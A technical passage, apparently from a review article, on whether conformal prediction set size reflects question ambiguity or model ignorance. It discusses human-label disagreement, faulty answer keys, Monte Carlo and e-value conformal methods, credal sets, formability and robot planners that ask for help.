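A single stray vote counts as a label, so an image that 49 people call a cat and one person calls a dog has two labels, just like an image with 25 votes for each. If each person accidentally picks a wrong label 1% of the time, about 40% of clear images will get a second label from 50 people. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) used a stricter criterion for the same dataset, keeping only the 857 of 10,000 images on which at least two labels each had 10% or more of the votes. By this standard, about 9% of the images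 are ambiguous, compared with 56% in the table. Vote entropy gives stray votes less weight, but a rank correlation restores some of that weight because it uses only the order of the images and not the size of the differences in entropy.

In MLRSNet, several labels often apply to the same image. People labelled one satellite image with airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees, which can all appear together. A classifier trained to name one category need not be less certain because the image also contains trees. This probably explains much of the near-zero correlation on this dataset.

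Set size also varies little when models are accurate, which is the saturation problem described earlier. On CIFAR-10H, the networks were right about 94% of the time, and their LAC sets averaged 1.04 labels. If no set was empty, at most 4% of the sets had more than one label. Even if these belonged to exactly the images with the most human labels, the correlation could reach only about 0.35, whereas Hagos and Lundström's conference slides list 1.0 as the ideal value. The clearest example is DenseNet-121, whose sets averaged 1.006 labels. Their size had a correlation of only 0.09 with the entropy of the network's own probabilities.

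These objections do not account for the FER+ results. Set size varied enough on FER+ to correlate strongly with softmax entropy, and faces are a plausible case of real ambiguity, for example between neutral and sad expressions. With LAC, correlations of about 0.4 suggest that set size partly reflects ambiguity but that most of its variation has other sources. The study did not measure ignorance separately, so it does not show how much of the remaining variation is due to ignorance.

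Hagos and Lundström also report that the sets rarely matched the human labels exactly, but two columns in their ImageNet-ReaL results are almost certainly swapped. Their slides give exact matches of 0.1% to 0.2% for LAC and a Hamming loss (the share of categories on which the set and the human labels disagree) of 0.37 to 0.59. With 1,000 categories, a loss of 0.37 would mean 370 disagreements per image, which is impossible for sets that average about two categories. Swapping the columns back gives exact matches for 37% to 59% of the LAC sets.

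### Evidence from language models and radio galaxies

Language models appear to follow human disagreement more closely, although the evidence concerns conformal scores rather than set size. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) had four Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters rate online comments for qualities such as offensiveness and violence. Across four datasets with several human ratings per comment, the models' conformal scores rose as annotators disagreed more.

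Part of this rise may be automatic, because the scores measure the mismatch between the model's prediction and each annotator's rating. Suppose a model gives one rating 90% and another 10%. If all annotators choose the first, the average LAC score is 0.1. If half choose the second, the average rises to 0.5, although the model is just as confident. Lai and colleagues also found that when models chose a rating no annotator had given, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. A narrow set of answers therefore does not necessarily mean that people would agree with it.

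The radio-galaxy study compared set size with human disagreement and with another measure of model uncertainty. Astronomers sort radio galaxies by shape into two main classes, FRI and FRII, and a rare hybrid class. Eight experts added labels to 1,256 images, bringing the average to 4.7 per image. The researchers calibrated the sets with labels drawn at random in proportion to the experts' votes, a method explained below. The other measure of uncertainty was the predictive entropy of a Bayesian neural network, which averages over many plausible versions of the network.

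At a coverage target of 87%, set size had a correlation of 0.30 with the entropy of the experts' labels and 0.15 with the entropy of the Bayesian network. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* takes this as evidence that the two methods measure different things, with set size closer to human ambiguity. The evidence is weak because the test set had only about 157 images, which gives each correlation a standard error of about 0.08, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The set sizes and the Bayesian entropies also came from different networks.

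Several experts also said that they chose FRII whenever the image was too blurred to decide, so images that left every expert unsure could get unanimous labels and count as unambiguous. Set size was a coarse measure too, because there were only three classes. Almost all sets had one class at 84% coverage, but many had two or three at 85%. The correlation of 0.30 may therefore understate how well set size tracks real ambiguity, but these data cannot show by how much.

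### What a single recorded answer does

Most tests record one answer per question even when experts disagree, and the way the key chooses this answer affects set size. Suppose experts agree on 60% of the questions and split 60 to 40 between two answers on the rest. A model knows these shares exactly and uses them as its probabilities. With α = 0.1 and many calibration questions, the LAC sets are:

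| Recorded answer | Minimum probability | Average size | Coverage of the key | Coverage of expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice | 60% | 1.0 | 100% | 84% |
| The choice of a random expert | 40% | 1.4 | 100% | 100% |

Coverage of expert opinion is the average share of experts whose answer is in the set. Both rows use the same model and questions. If the key records the majority's choice, the ambiguity disappears from the calibration data, and the sets leave out answers that 40% of the experts support. A key that accepted both answers would also allow sets of one option, provided that a set containing either answer counted as correct. Ambiguity therefore enlarges the sets only if the key records answers that the model cannot predict.

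Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect of majority labels in dermatology. Their classifier chose among 419 skin conditions from up to six photographs per case. For each case, several dermatologists had each ranked the conditions they found plausible. The researchers gave a weight of 1 to the condition ranked first, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third, and tied conditions shared the weight of their place. They then added the weights for each condition and scaled the totals to sum to one. For example, if one doctor lists eczema and then psoriasis, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema gets 40% and psoriasis 60%.

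Stutz and colleagues first calibrated LAC sets in the usual way, treating only the condition with the highest share as the correct answer. The sets reached the 73% coverage target for these labels but covered only 62% of expert opinion. In one case they left out melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer that experts had listed as a possible condition.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

To close this gap, Stutz and colleagues developed Monte Carlo conformal prediction. It builds the sets like split conformal prediction but computes the threshold from the whole range of expert opinion:

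1. For each of the n calibration examples, draw m answers at random in proportion to the experts' shares. An answer with a share of 40% is drawn about 40% of the time.
2. Compute the conformal score of every drawn answer, which gives m × n scores.
3. Take the ⌈(1 − α) · m · (n + 1)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold.

With nine examples, ten draws each and α = 0.2, the threshold is the 80th smallest of 90 scores. In the dermatology test, the method raised coverage of expert opinion to the target of 73%, and the average set size rose from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions with the same classifier. Average set sizes from majority labels are therefore not comparable with those from expert distributions, even at the same nominal coverage.

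With one draw per example, the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction and keeps the coverage guarantee of 1 − α, but the threshold depends heavily on which answers are drawn. With m draws per example, the threshold is more stable but the guarantee weakens to 1 − 2α, so a target of 73% guarantees only 46%. The usual argument about ranks no longer applies, because the calibration set contains m copies of each example but the new input appears only once. The proof instead treats the draws as m separate calibration sets and averages their p-values. Because these p-values depend on each other, their average is guaranteed to be a valid p-value only after it is doubled.

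Coverage stayed close to 1 − α in the experiments. Stutz and colleagues also offer a version that guarantees coverage of almost 1 − α by using part of the calibration data to correct the averaged p-values. The radio-galaxy researchers had too few images to do this, so they included an option if any of their 100 draws would have included it. This restores the guarantee but can only enlarge the sets.

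Gauthier and colleagues restore the guarantee of 1 − α with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose expected value is at most one. By Markov's inequality, such a quantity reaches 1/α with probability at most α. They use the ratio

e = (score of the candidate) / (average of the n calibration scores and the candidate's score).

If the examples are exchangeable, this ratio has an expected value of one for the correct answer. Each draw of labels gives one e-value per option, and the average of several e-values is still an e-value, even if they depend on each other. The method averages each option's e-values over the m draws and includes every option whose average is below 1/α. At α = 0.3, this leaves out an option only if its score is at least about 3.3 times the average score.

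Gauthier and colleagues compared Monte Carlo conformal prediction with the e-value method on the 857 ambiguous CIFAR-10H images, with a target of 70% coverage and up to 20 draws per image. The Monte Carlo method's coverage was close to 70%. The e-value sets, which have the stronger guarantee, covered about 90% and were larger. Setting α to 0.15 would also let the Monte Carlo method guarantee 70%, and the researchers expect this to give about 85% coverage. The Monte Carlo method is better for comparing average set sizes because its actual coverage is closer to the target.

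Both methods treat expert opinion as the standard, so flaws in that opinion affect their results. If experts default to one answer when they are unsure, as the astronomers did, the drawn labels show less ambiguity than there is, and the sets are too small.

### Errors in the answer key

A wrong answer key also affects set size, even though the question itself may have a clear answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) gives an example from MMLU that asks which biotic factor (one involving living things) could affect population growth. The key lists destruction of the ozone layer, but the correct option is a sudden fall in the supply of animals for food. A model that answers correctly gives the listed answer little probability, so its prediction set omits that answer and counts as a miss.

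*Lie to Me* (2026) cites an estimate that about 6.7% of the recorded answers in MMLU are wrong. The errors are concentrated in virology, professional medicine and college mathematics. If a model's sets never include these wrong answers, these questions account for 6.7 of the 10 percentage points of misses allowed at α = 0.1. The sets must then include the correct answer on 0.90/0.933, or 96.5%, of the other questions, an effective error rate of about 3.5%, which requires larger sets. At α = 0.05, the sets must include at least a quarter of the wrong recorded answers, because perfect coverage of the other questions gives only 93.3% coverage overall.

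Questions with two defensible answers also use up some of the allowed misses. Suppose another 6% of the questions have two equally good answers and the model's sets contain only one of them. The sets then miss the recorded answer on half of these questions, which adds three percentage points to the miss rate. At α = 0.1, these misses and those caused by wrong keys leave only 0.3 points for the model's own mistakes.

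Harder versions of a test can have more such problems. MMLU-Pro's creators expanded MMLU's questions from four options to ten, using a language model to write the added wrong options. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces two kinds of error to this step. In a virology question, one of the new options was also defensible, and textbooks disagree about which answer is right. In a calculus problem, the answer key changed from the correct 209.1 metres to an incorrect 198.7 metres. The virology question can enlarge a well-informed model's prediction set, while the main effect of the calculus error is that the set omits the answer marked correct.

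Image datasets have similar faults. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists several kinds of label error in ImageNet. Some labels are plainly wrong, such as "stopwatch" for a digital watch. Some photographs show several objects but have a label for only one. Other labels are too broad, such as "mushroom" for an agaric. A prediction set may contain both "mushroom" and "agaric" even when the model is not uncertain about what the picture shows.

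Whether a question counts as ambiguous can also depend on what the model could be expected to have learned. One question in the audit of multiple-choice benchmarks asks what a self-referential book by someone named Kramer might be about, and the recorded answer is a coffee table. The audit classes the question as underspecified because nothing in it favours a coffee table over a bedside table. But the answer comes from an episode of the sitcom *Seinfeld*, so for a model that could have learned the plot, a large set reflects a gap in what it learned rather than an ambiguous question.

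Faulty labels can distort comparisons of set size even when all models face the same labels. When α is small, as explained earlier, a faulty key enlarges the sets of a strong model that gives the wrong recorded answers almost no probability. A weaker model that gives them 20% is less affected, so the strong model can end up with the larger average set size because it correctly gives those answers little probability. *Lie to Me* argues that label errors should not affect comparisons between models because all models face the same ones, which is reasonable for the paper's subject, whether models disclose hints they have used.

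## Testing whether a large set reflects ambiguity or ignorance

An evaluator cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance using only one model's probabilities and a single recorded answer per question, as tests A and B illustrated. The missing evidence can come from other models, extra information, several human answers to each question, or retraining the model, listed roughly in order of increasing resources required.

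### Comparing a pool of models

The easiest test is to run several models on the same questions at the same coverage and average the set sizes for each question. If a question has two defensible answers, every model with the relevant knowledge should include both in its set. If only some models have large sets, those models probably lack knowledge that the others have.

Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, compared this average with human disagreement. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged, for each pair of sentences, whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The pairs come from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI. One pool consisted of 24 small BERT models trained on the same data. The other had 25 classifiers, made by training five language models of about one billion parameters on five separate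 portions of the data. The rank correlations with the entropy of the human answers were:

| Measure for each pair | SNLI, small models | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, small models | MNLI, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average LAC set size, α = 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average LAC set size, α = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.18 |
| Average LAC set size, α = 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
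| Average entropy of the models' probabilities | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Share of models that miss the majority's answer | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Pooling two dozen models therefore did not produce a good measure of ambiguity. The correlations may understate the link, because ChaosNLI includes only pairs on which the original annotators disagreed and so has few clear cases for comparison. But the study also found a more basic problem, which is that average set size tended to be small both for pairs that nearly all models labelled correctly and for pairs that nearly all labelled incorrectly. The models also failed more often on pairs that divided people. In 67% of comparisons between an SNLI pair that most of the larger models got wrong and one that most got right, human disagreement was higher on the first. Some ambiguous pairs thus get small sets because the models all give them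 the same label.

One possible reason is that the models were trained only on the majority's answer for each pair, which penalised any probability they gave to a minority view. On DynaSent, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment, Mickus and colleagues instead trained the classifiers on the share of annotators who chose each label. For the larger models, the correlation at α = 0.1 rose only from 0.13 to 0.18, and at α = 0.2 it was negative with either kind of training. DynaSent has only five human labels per sentence, so its measure of disagreement is imprecise.

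Large sets across the whole pool can also occur because the models all lack the same fact. Language models learn from overlapping text, and none of them learns a fact that is missing from it. The earlier question about Kramer's coffee-table book would appear ambiguous if no model in the pool had learned the sitcom's plot. Questions with large sets for every model are therefore only candidates for ambiguity, and people should check at least a sample of them.

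### Adding information

A second test gives the model something more to work with and measures how much the sets shrink. Zhang and Bates provide the theory for this. They start from the loss mentioned earlier, which for a set Γ and a correct answer Y is

loss = |Γ| + (1/λ) · 1(Y ∉ Γ),

where the last factor is 1 if the set misses the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Since including an option costs 1 and leaving out one with probability p_k costs p_k/λ on average, the smallest possible expected loss for an input is

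H_λ = min(1, p_1/λ) + … + min(1, p_K/λ).

Zhang and Bates treat H_λ as a kind of entropy. The information gain I_λ is how much H_λ falls, on average, when the model receives the additional information. Suppose two answers each have a probability of 50%, and a hint then reveals which one is correct. For λ = 0.4, H_λ falls from 2 to 1, so the gain is one option. For λ = 0.8, it falls from 1.25 to 1, so the gain is 0.25.

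Averaging I_λ over all λ between 0 and 1 gives Shannon information. To see why, note that the average of min(1, p/λ) for one option is p − p ln p. Summing over all options gives one plus the Shannon entropy, and the one cancels when the sum after the hint is subtracted from the sum before it. In the example, the average gain is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers.

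To bound the reduction in an actual experiment, let λ₁ be LAC's minimum probability without the extra information and λ₂ the minimum with it. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the corresponding shares of misses, and D₁ and D₂ the extra loss caused by errors in the model's probabilities. Then

I_λ₂ − D₂ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₂ ≤ reduction in average set size ≤ I_λ₁ + D₁ + (ε₂ − ε₁)/λ₁.

The upper limit comes from comparing both collections of sets at λ₁. If the probabilities are correct, the sets without the information have the lowest possible loss at λ₁. The sets with the information use a different threshold, so their loss at λ₁ may not be the lowest possible, and the loss therefore falls by at most I_λ₁. The lower limit comes from the same comparison at λ₂.

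Coverage has to match because of the terms with ε. If the minimum probability is 0.05, a one-percentage-point difference in coverage shifts the limits by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 options, which may be as large as the effect under study.

Zhang and Bates tested the theory in 11 settings: three artificial datasets, four tables of measurements and four image collections. For the images, the model first received a blurred version, then also the detail the blur had removed. As the calibration and test samples grew, the measured reductions moved towards the predicted range. To compute the limits of that range on real data, the researchers had to treat the model's probabilities as correct, so they regard these results as support for the theory rather than a strict test of it. With few calibration examples and many classes, the limits were too wide to be useful.

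Small calibration sets also produced results that cannot be correct. The added information sometimes appeared to shrink the prediction sets more after the researchers degraded it with noise or blur, which can only remove information. These reversals became smaller with more calibration examples, so an evaluator who sees a small reduction in set size should repeat the comparison over many calibration samples before drawing a conclusion.

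The choice between set size and Shannon information also matters in practice. In another experiment, Zhang and Bates added groups of features one at a time, each time choosing the group that scored best on a given criterion. On CIFAR-100, LAC sets averaged 12.7 categories when they chose by set-size reduction, 12.9 by accuracy, 13.8 by Shannon information and 14.2 at random. Set-size reduction did best partly because the experiment judged the criteria by set size.

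### Added context and added training

A drop in set size does not by itself show why the set was originally large. For example, a blurred photograph may look equally like a cat and a dog, and no amount of training would settle which it is. Extra context, such as the missing detail, can remove this ambiguity because it changes the input.

Context can also make up for ignorance. Suppose a model is asked, "In which year did the war end?" If specifying the Thirty Years' War shrinks the set, the original wording was ambiguous. If the question already names the war, adding a passage from a history book doesn't change the question's meaning, so a smaller set indicates that the model didn't know the date or failed to recall it. An evaluator should test clarifications and reference facts separately and recompute the threshold for each. An irrelevant passage of similar length is a useful control, because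 any change to a prompt can alter a model's probabilities.

Additional training tests for ignorance more directly, but it takes more compute. The evaluator trains the model on increasing amounts of data and plots average set size at matched coverage. At full coverage, the curve could fall for test B but would stay flat for test A. However, a curve that levels off does not prove ambiguity, because the model may be too small or the new data may lack the relevant facts. A falling curve does not prove ignorance either. If the training data contain the test questions and their recorded answers, the model can memorise which of two defensible answers the key lists, so even ambiguous questions get small sets.

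Estimating ignorance first and training only where it is high would take less work. Some models can estimate it, for example from disagreement within an ensemble. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *probly*, a paper that introduces a software package for measuring uncertainty. They used active learning, in which a model repeatedly selects the examples that people should label next. Selecting by total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity, worked at least as well as selecting by ignorance, which should have worked best if the estimates were good. On two datasets of tabular data, most of the uncertainty methods did not beat an ordinary model trained on randomly chosen examples. Hofman and colleagues suggest that examples near the boundary between two classes are useful for learning even when their labels are noisy. They also note that the problem may be the estimates of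 ignorance rather than the idea.

### Predicting sets of distributions

If several people have answered each question, an evaluator can see how ambiguous a question is directly from the spread of their answers. A model can then learn to predict this spread and indicate how sure it is of the prediction. It can express both with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that might describe the answers.

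When a question has three possible answers, each probability distribution over them can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one answer, and the centre represents an even split. A small credal set near the centre indicates that the question is ambiguous. A set that covers most of the triangle indicates ignorance, because it leaves open whether the question is ambiguous.

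A prediction set can be the same size whether the cause is ambiguity or ignorance. Suppose both models in one ensemble give each of two answers 50%, while in another ensemble one model gives the first answer 90% and the other gives it 10%. The average probabilities are 50% in both ensembles, but the first credal set is a single point and the second is a line between the two models' distributions. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the smallest set of answers that reaches a target coverage for every distribution in a credal set, including some answers only part of the time if necessary. At 90% coverage, this set averages 1.8 answers for both ensembles. Building a separate set for each model reveals the difference, because the models that agree on an even split still need an average of 1.8 answers each, while the models that disagree need only one each.

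Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, use split conformal prediction to give credal sets a coverage guarantee:

1. Train a model to predict the share of people who choose each answer.
2. For each calibration example, measure the distance between the predicted shares and the actual ones.
3. Compute a threshold from these distances in the usual way.
4. For a new input, include every distribution whose distance from the prediction is below the threshold.

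The experiment tested the method on 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with 500 for calibration, 500 for testing and the rest for training. On average over ten random splits, the credal sets contained the human distribution at least as often as the target required.

This guarantee does not ensure that extent measures ignorance about a particular input. Total variation, a common measure of distance, gives every input the same radius. Credal sets then differ in extent only where they meet the edge of the triangle, so an unfamiliar sentence pair gets about as large a region as a familiar one. Javanmardi and colleagues also tried a model that predicts a distribution over possible shares, which can be narrow for some inputs and wide for others. This model can represent differences in ignorance, but it may not represent them correctly. Hofman and colleagues found that evidential models, which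 learn a distribution over distributions from ordinary single labels, were among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images.

The number of annotators also affects how wide a credal set is. If opinion is evenly divided, the observed share has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 people and 22 points with five. In experiments with artificial data, Javanmardi and colleagues found that the threshold shrank as the number of answers per example grew from 1 to 100. A credal set may therefore be wide only because too few people answered.

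Results on CIFAR-10H show how much one shared radius can cost. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* built credal sets of this kind and turned them into sets of categories with a 90% coverage target for each image:

| Images whose credal set contains the human distribution | Images whose category set covers at least 90% of the votes | Average number of categories |
|---|---|---|
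| 90% | 97% | 6.55 |
| 80% | 93% | 1.72 |
| 70% | 84% | 1.18 |

A minority of images with poorly predicted votes can raise the radius and enlarge the sets for all the others, so the jump to 6.55 categories does not mean that the classifier was ignorant about most images. Suppose the classifier gives one category 100%. With a radius of 10 percentage points, that category alone is enough to guarantee 90% coverage. With a radius of 20 points, the credal set includes distributions that give 20% to any one of the other nine categories. To guarantee 90% coverage for all of them, the prediction set must include each of the nine half the time, for an average size of 5.5.

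Credal sets built from an ensemble's predictions do not share a single radius, because their width depends on how much the models disagree about each input. But models in an ensemble can share errors, and without further calibration these credal sets were too narrow. The resulting prediction sets covered at least 90% of the human votes for only 52% of CIFAR-10 images and 61% of ChaosNLI pairs. Calibrating against human votes raised both figures to about 90%. It also raised the average set size from 1.09 to 1.45 of the ten categories on CIFAR-10, and from 2.00 to 2.40 of the three answers on ChaosNLI.

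Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) measure ambiguity and ignorance separately in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They take the lowest entropy of any distribution in the credal set as ambiguity, the highest as total uncertainty, and the difference as ignorance. In tests on dermatology cases and on CIFAR-10H images of airplanes, cars and birds, the credal sets contained the distribution derived from human annotations at about the target rate. But in the two dermatology cases they discuss in detail, the formula attributed all the uncertainty to ignorance, even though the experts had disagreed. Ambiguity came out as zero because both credal sets included a distribution with 100% on "medium risk", which has zero entropy.

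With the score they used, the measured ambiguity is zero for every input, even when the model correctly predicts an even split. A distribution enters the credal set if the average of the model's scores for the answers, weighted by that distribution, reaches a threshold. This average cannot exceed the highest score, so if any distribution qualifies, the one with all its weight on the top-scoring answer does too, which makes the ambiguity zero. Scores based on distance do not have this defect, because a small region around an even split does not reach the corners of the triangle, where one answer has all the weight.

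### Retraining with each candidate answer

The test that takes the most compute measures how easily new data would change the model's predictions. It builds on full conformal prediction, which adds the new question to the calibration data with each candidate answer in turn, retrains the model, and includes the candidate in the prediction set if it passes the threshold. Zargarbashi and colleagues explain why the difference in size between these sets and split conformal sets is linked to ignorance.

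Suppose two versions of a model are equally plausible, given the data so far. One gives an answer 90% and the other gives it 10%, so the average is 50%. Adding the question with this answer to the data makes the first version nine times as plausible as the second, and the average rises to 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. If both versions had given the answer 50%, it would not have risen at all. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the increase, here 32 percentage points, the model's formability. For a model that updates by Bayes' rule, they prove that

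variance of the answer's probability across plausible models = average probability × formability.

In the example, both sides of the identity equal 0.16. The variance is a standard measure of ignorance because the predictions of plausible models differ most where the data don't determine the answer. The identity holds because the update weights each version of the model by the probability it assigned to the answer. The new average is the mean of the squared probabilities divided by their mean, and subtracting the old average leaves the variance divided by the mean.

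When formability is high, retraining on a wrong answer can raise that answer's probability above the threshold, which makes the full conformal sets larger. But retraining also uses the calibration examples to improve the model, which tends to make the sets smaller. On CIFAR-10 and on CoraML, a network of linked documents, the full sets started out larger than the split sets. As Zargarbashi and colleagues added training or calibration data, the difference disappeared, and then the full sets became smaller than the split sets.

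Because the two effects can cancel out, the gap in set size is a poor measure of ignorance by itself. It also reduces a continuous change in probability to a yes or no for each answer. Zargarbashi and colleagues instead recommend multiplying each answer's formability by its average probability and summing over all answers. In their experiment with moving clusters, described earlier, this measure fell as ignorance fell.

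The experiments on real images and graphs tested whether the measure could identify wrong predictions. It was often as good as the best existing methods and sometimes better. This makes the measure useful, but it doesn't show that the measure separates ambiguity from ignorance, since ambiguous inputs also lead to errors. Only the experiments on artificial data tested that separation directly.

The test requires one retraining for every candidate answer, so 1,000 questions with four options require 4,000 retrainings. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested small Qwen and Llama models on multiple-choice questions, replacing each retraining with a single update to a small set of added weights. They do not consider these results comparable with those for images and graphs, and say it is an open question whether language models give a clear formability signal.

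### Robots that ask for help

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language have to act on this distinction. The planner in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) uses a language model to propose next actions and conformal prediction to select the set of plausible ones. The robot carries out the action if the set contains only one, and asks a person if it contains more.

Suppose a user says "bring me the cup" and there is a red cup and a blue one on the table. The set should contain both options, and the robot should ask which one to bring because only the user knows. Now suppose the user says "put the soup where it will keep until tomorrow". The instruction is clear, but the planner's set contains both the refrigerator and the cupboard. Asking would prevent a mistake this time, but the robot would need to ask again next time unless someone improved the planner.

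The number of questions a robot asks does not show whether its planner is good. If 20 of 100 instructions leave a choice between two equally likely objects, and another 25 are clear but confuse the planner, the robot asks 45 questions. A perfectly informed planner would need at most 20, and fewer if some errors are allowed. If it never asked and picked one of the two objects each time, it would be wrong on about 10 of the 100 instructions, which meets a 90% success target. To meet a 95% target, it would have to ask about at least 10 of the 20 ambiguous instructions.

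Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, aim to match the planner's uncertainty to the ambiguity of the task. Their method guides the language model, without additional training, to account for its own uncertainty when planning. Combined with conformal prediction, it kept the statistical guarantee of success while asking fewer unnecessary questions. They also warn that a planner may be confident in an action that is unsafe or contrary to the user's wishes. If its set contains only that action, a rule based on set size will not make the robot ask.

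A robot can also collect the human answers that the credal-set methods need by asking its users questions. If users in the same situation ask for different cups, the instruction is ambiguous and the robot should keep asking. If they all choose the refrigerator, the planner lacked knowledge, and their replies can serve as training examples.

### From pattern to next step

No single pattern is conclusive, so the causes below are only the most likely ones and should be confirmed with a second test when a mistake would have serious consequences.

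| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Sets are large for all models, and people disagree | Ambiguity | Accept several answers or reword the question |
| Sets are large for all models, but people agree | Ignorance that the models share | Add training data or reference material on the subject |
| Sets are large for one model, while others give small, correct ones | Ignorance in that model | Use a better model or train this one further |
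| Sets shrink when the wording becomes more specific | Ambiguity in the original wording | Ask the user or add the missing detail |
| Sets shrink when the model receives relevant facts and the question stays the same | Ignorance | Let the model look up facts, or train it on them |
| Sets shrink with more training data, at equal coverage | Ignorance, unless the data contain the test answers | Check for copied questions, then continue until the size levels off |
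| Retraining on any candidate answer easily raises its probability | Ignorance | Label more examples of the same kind |
| Sets are small for all models but miss the recorded answer | A shared error, a faulty key or an ambiguous question | Have several people answer the question |
| The result changes with the calibration sample | Too few calibration examples | Enlarge the calibration set and repeat the test |
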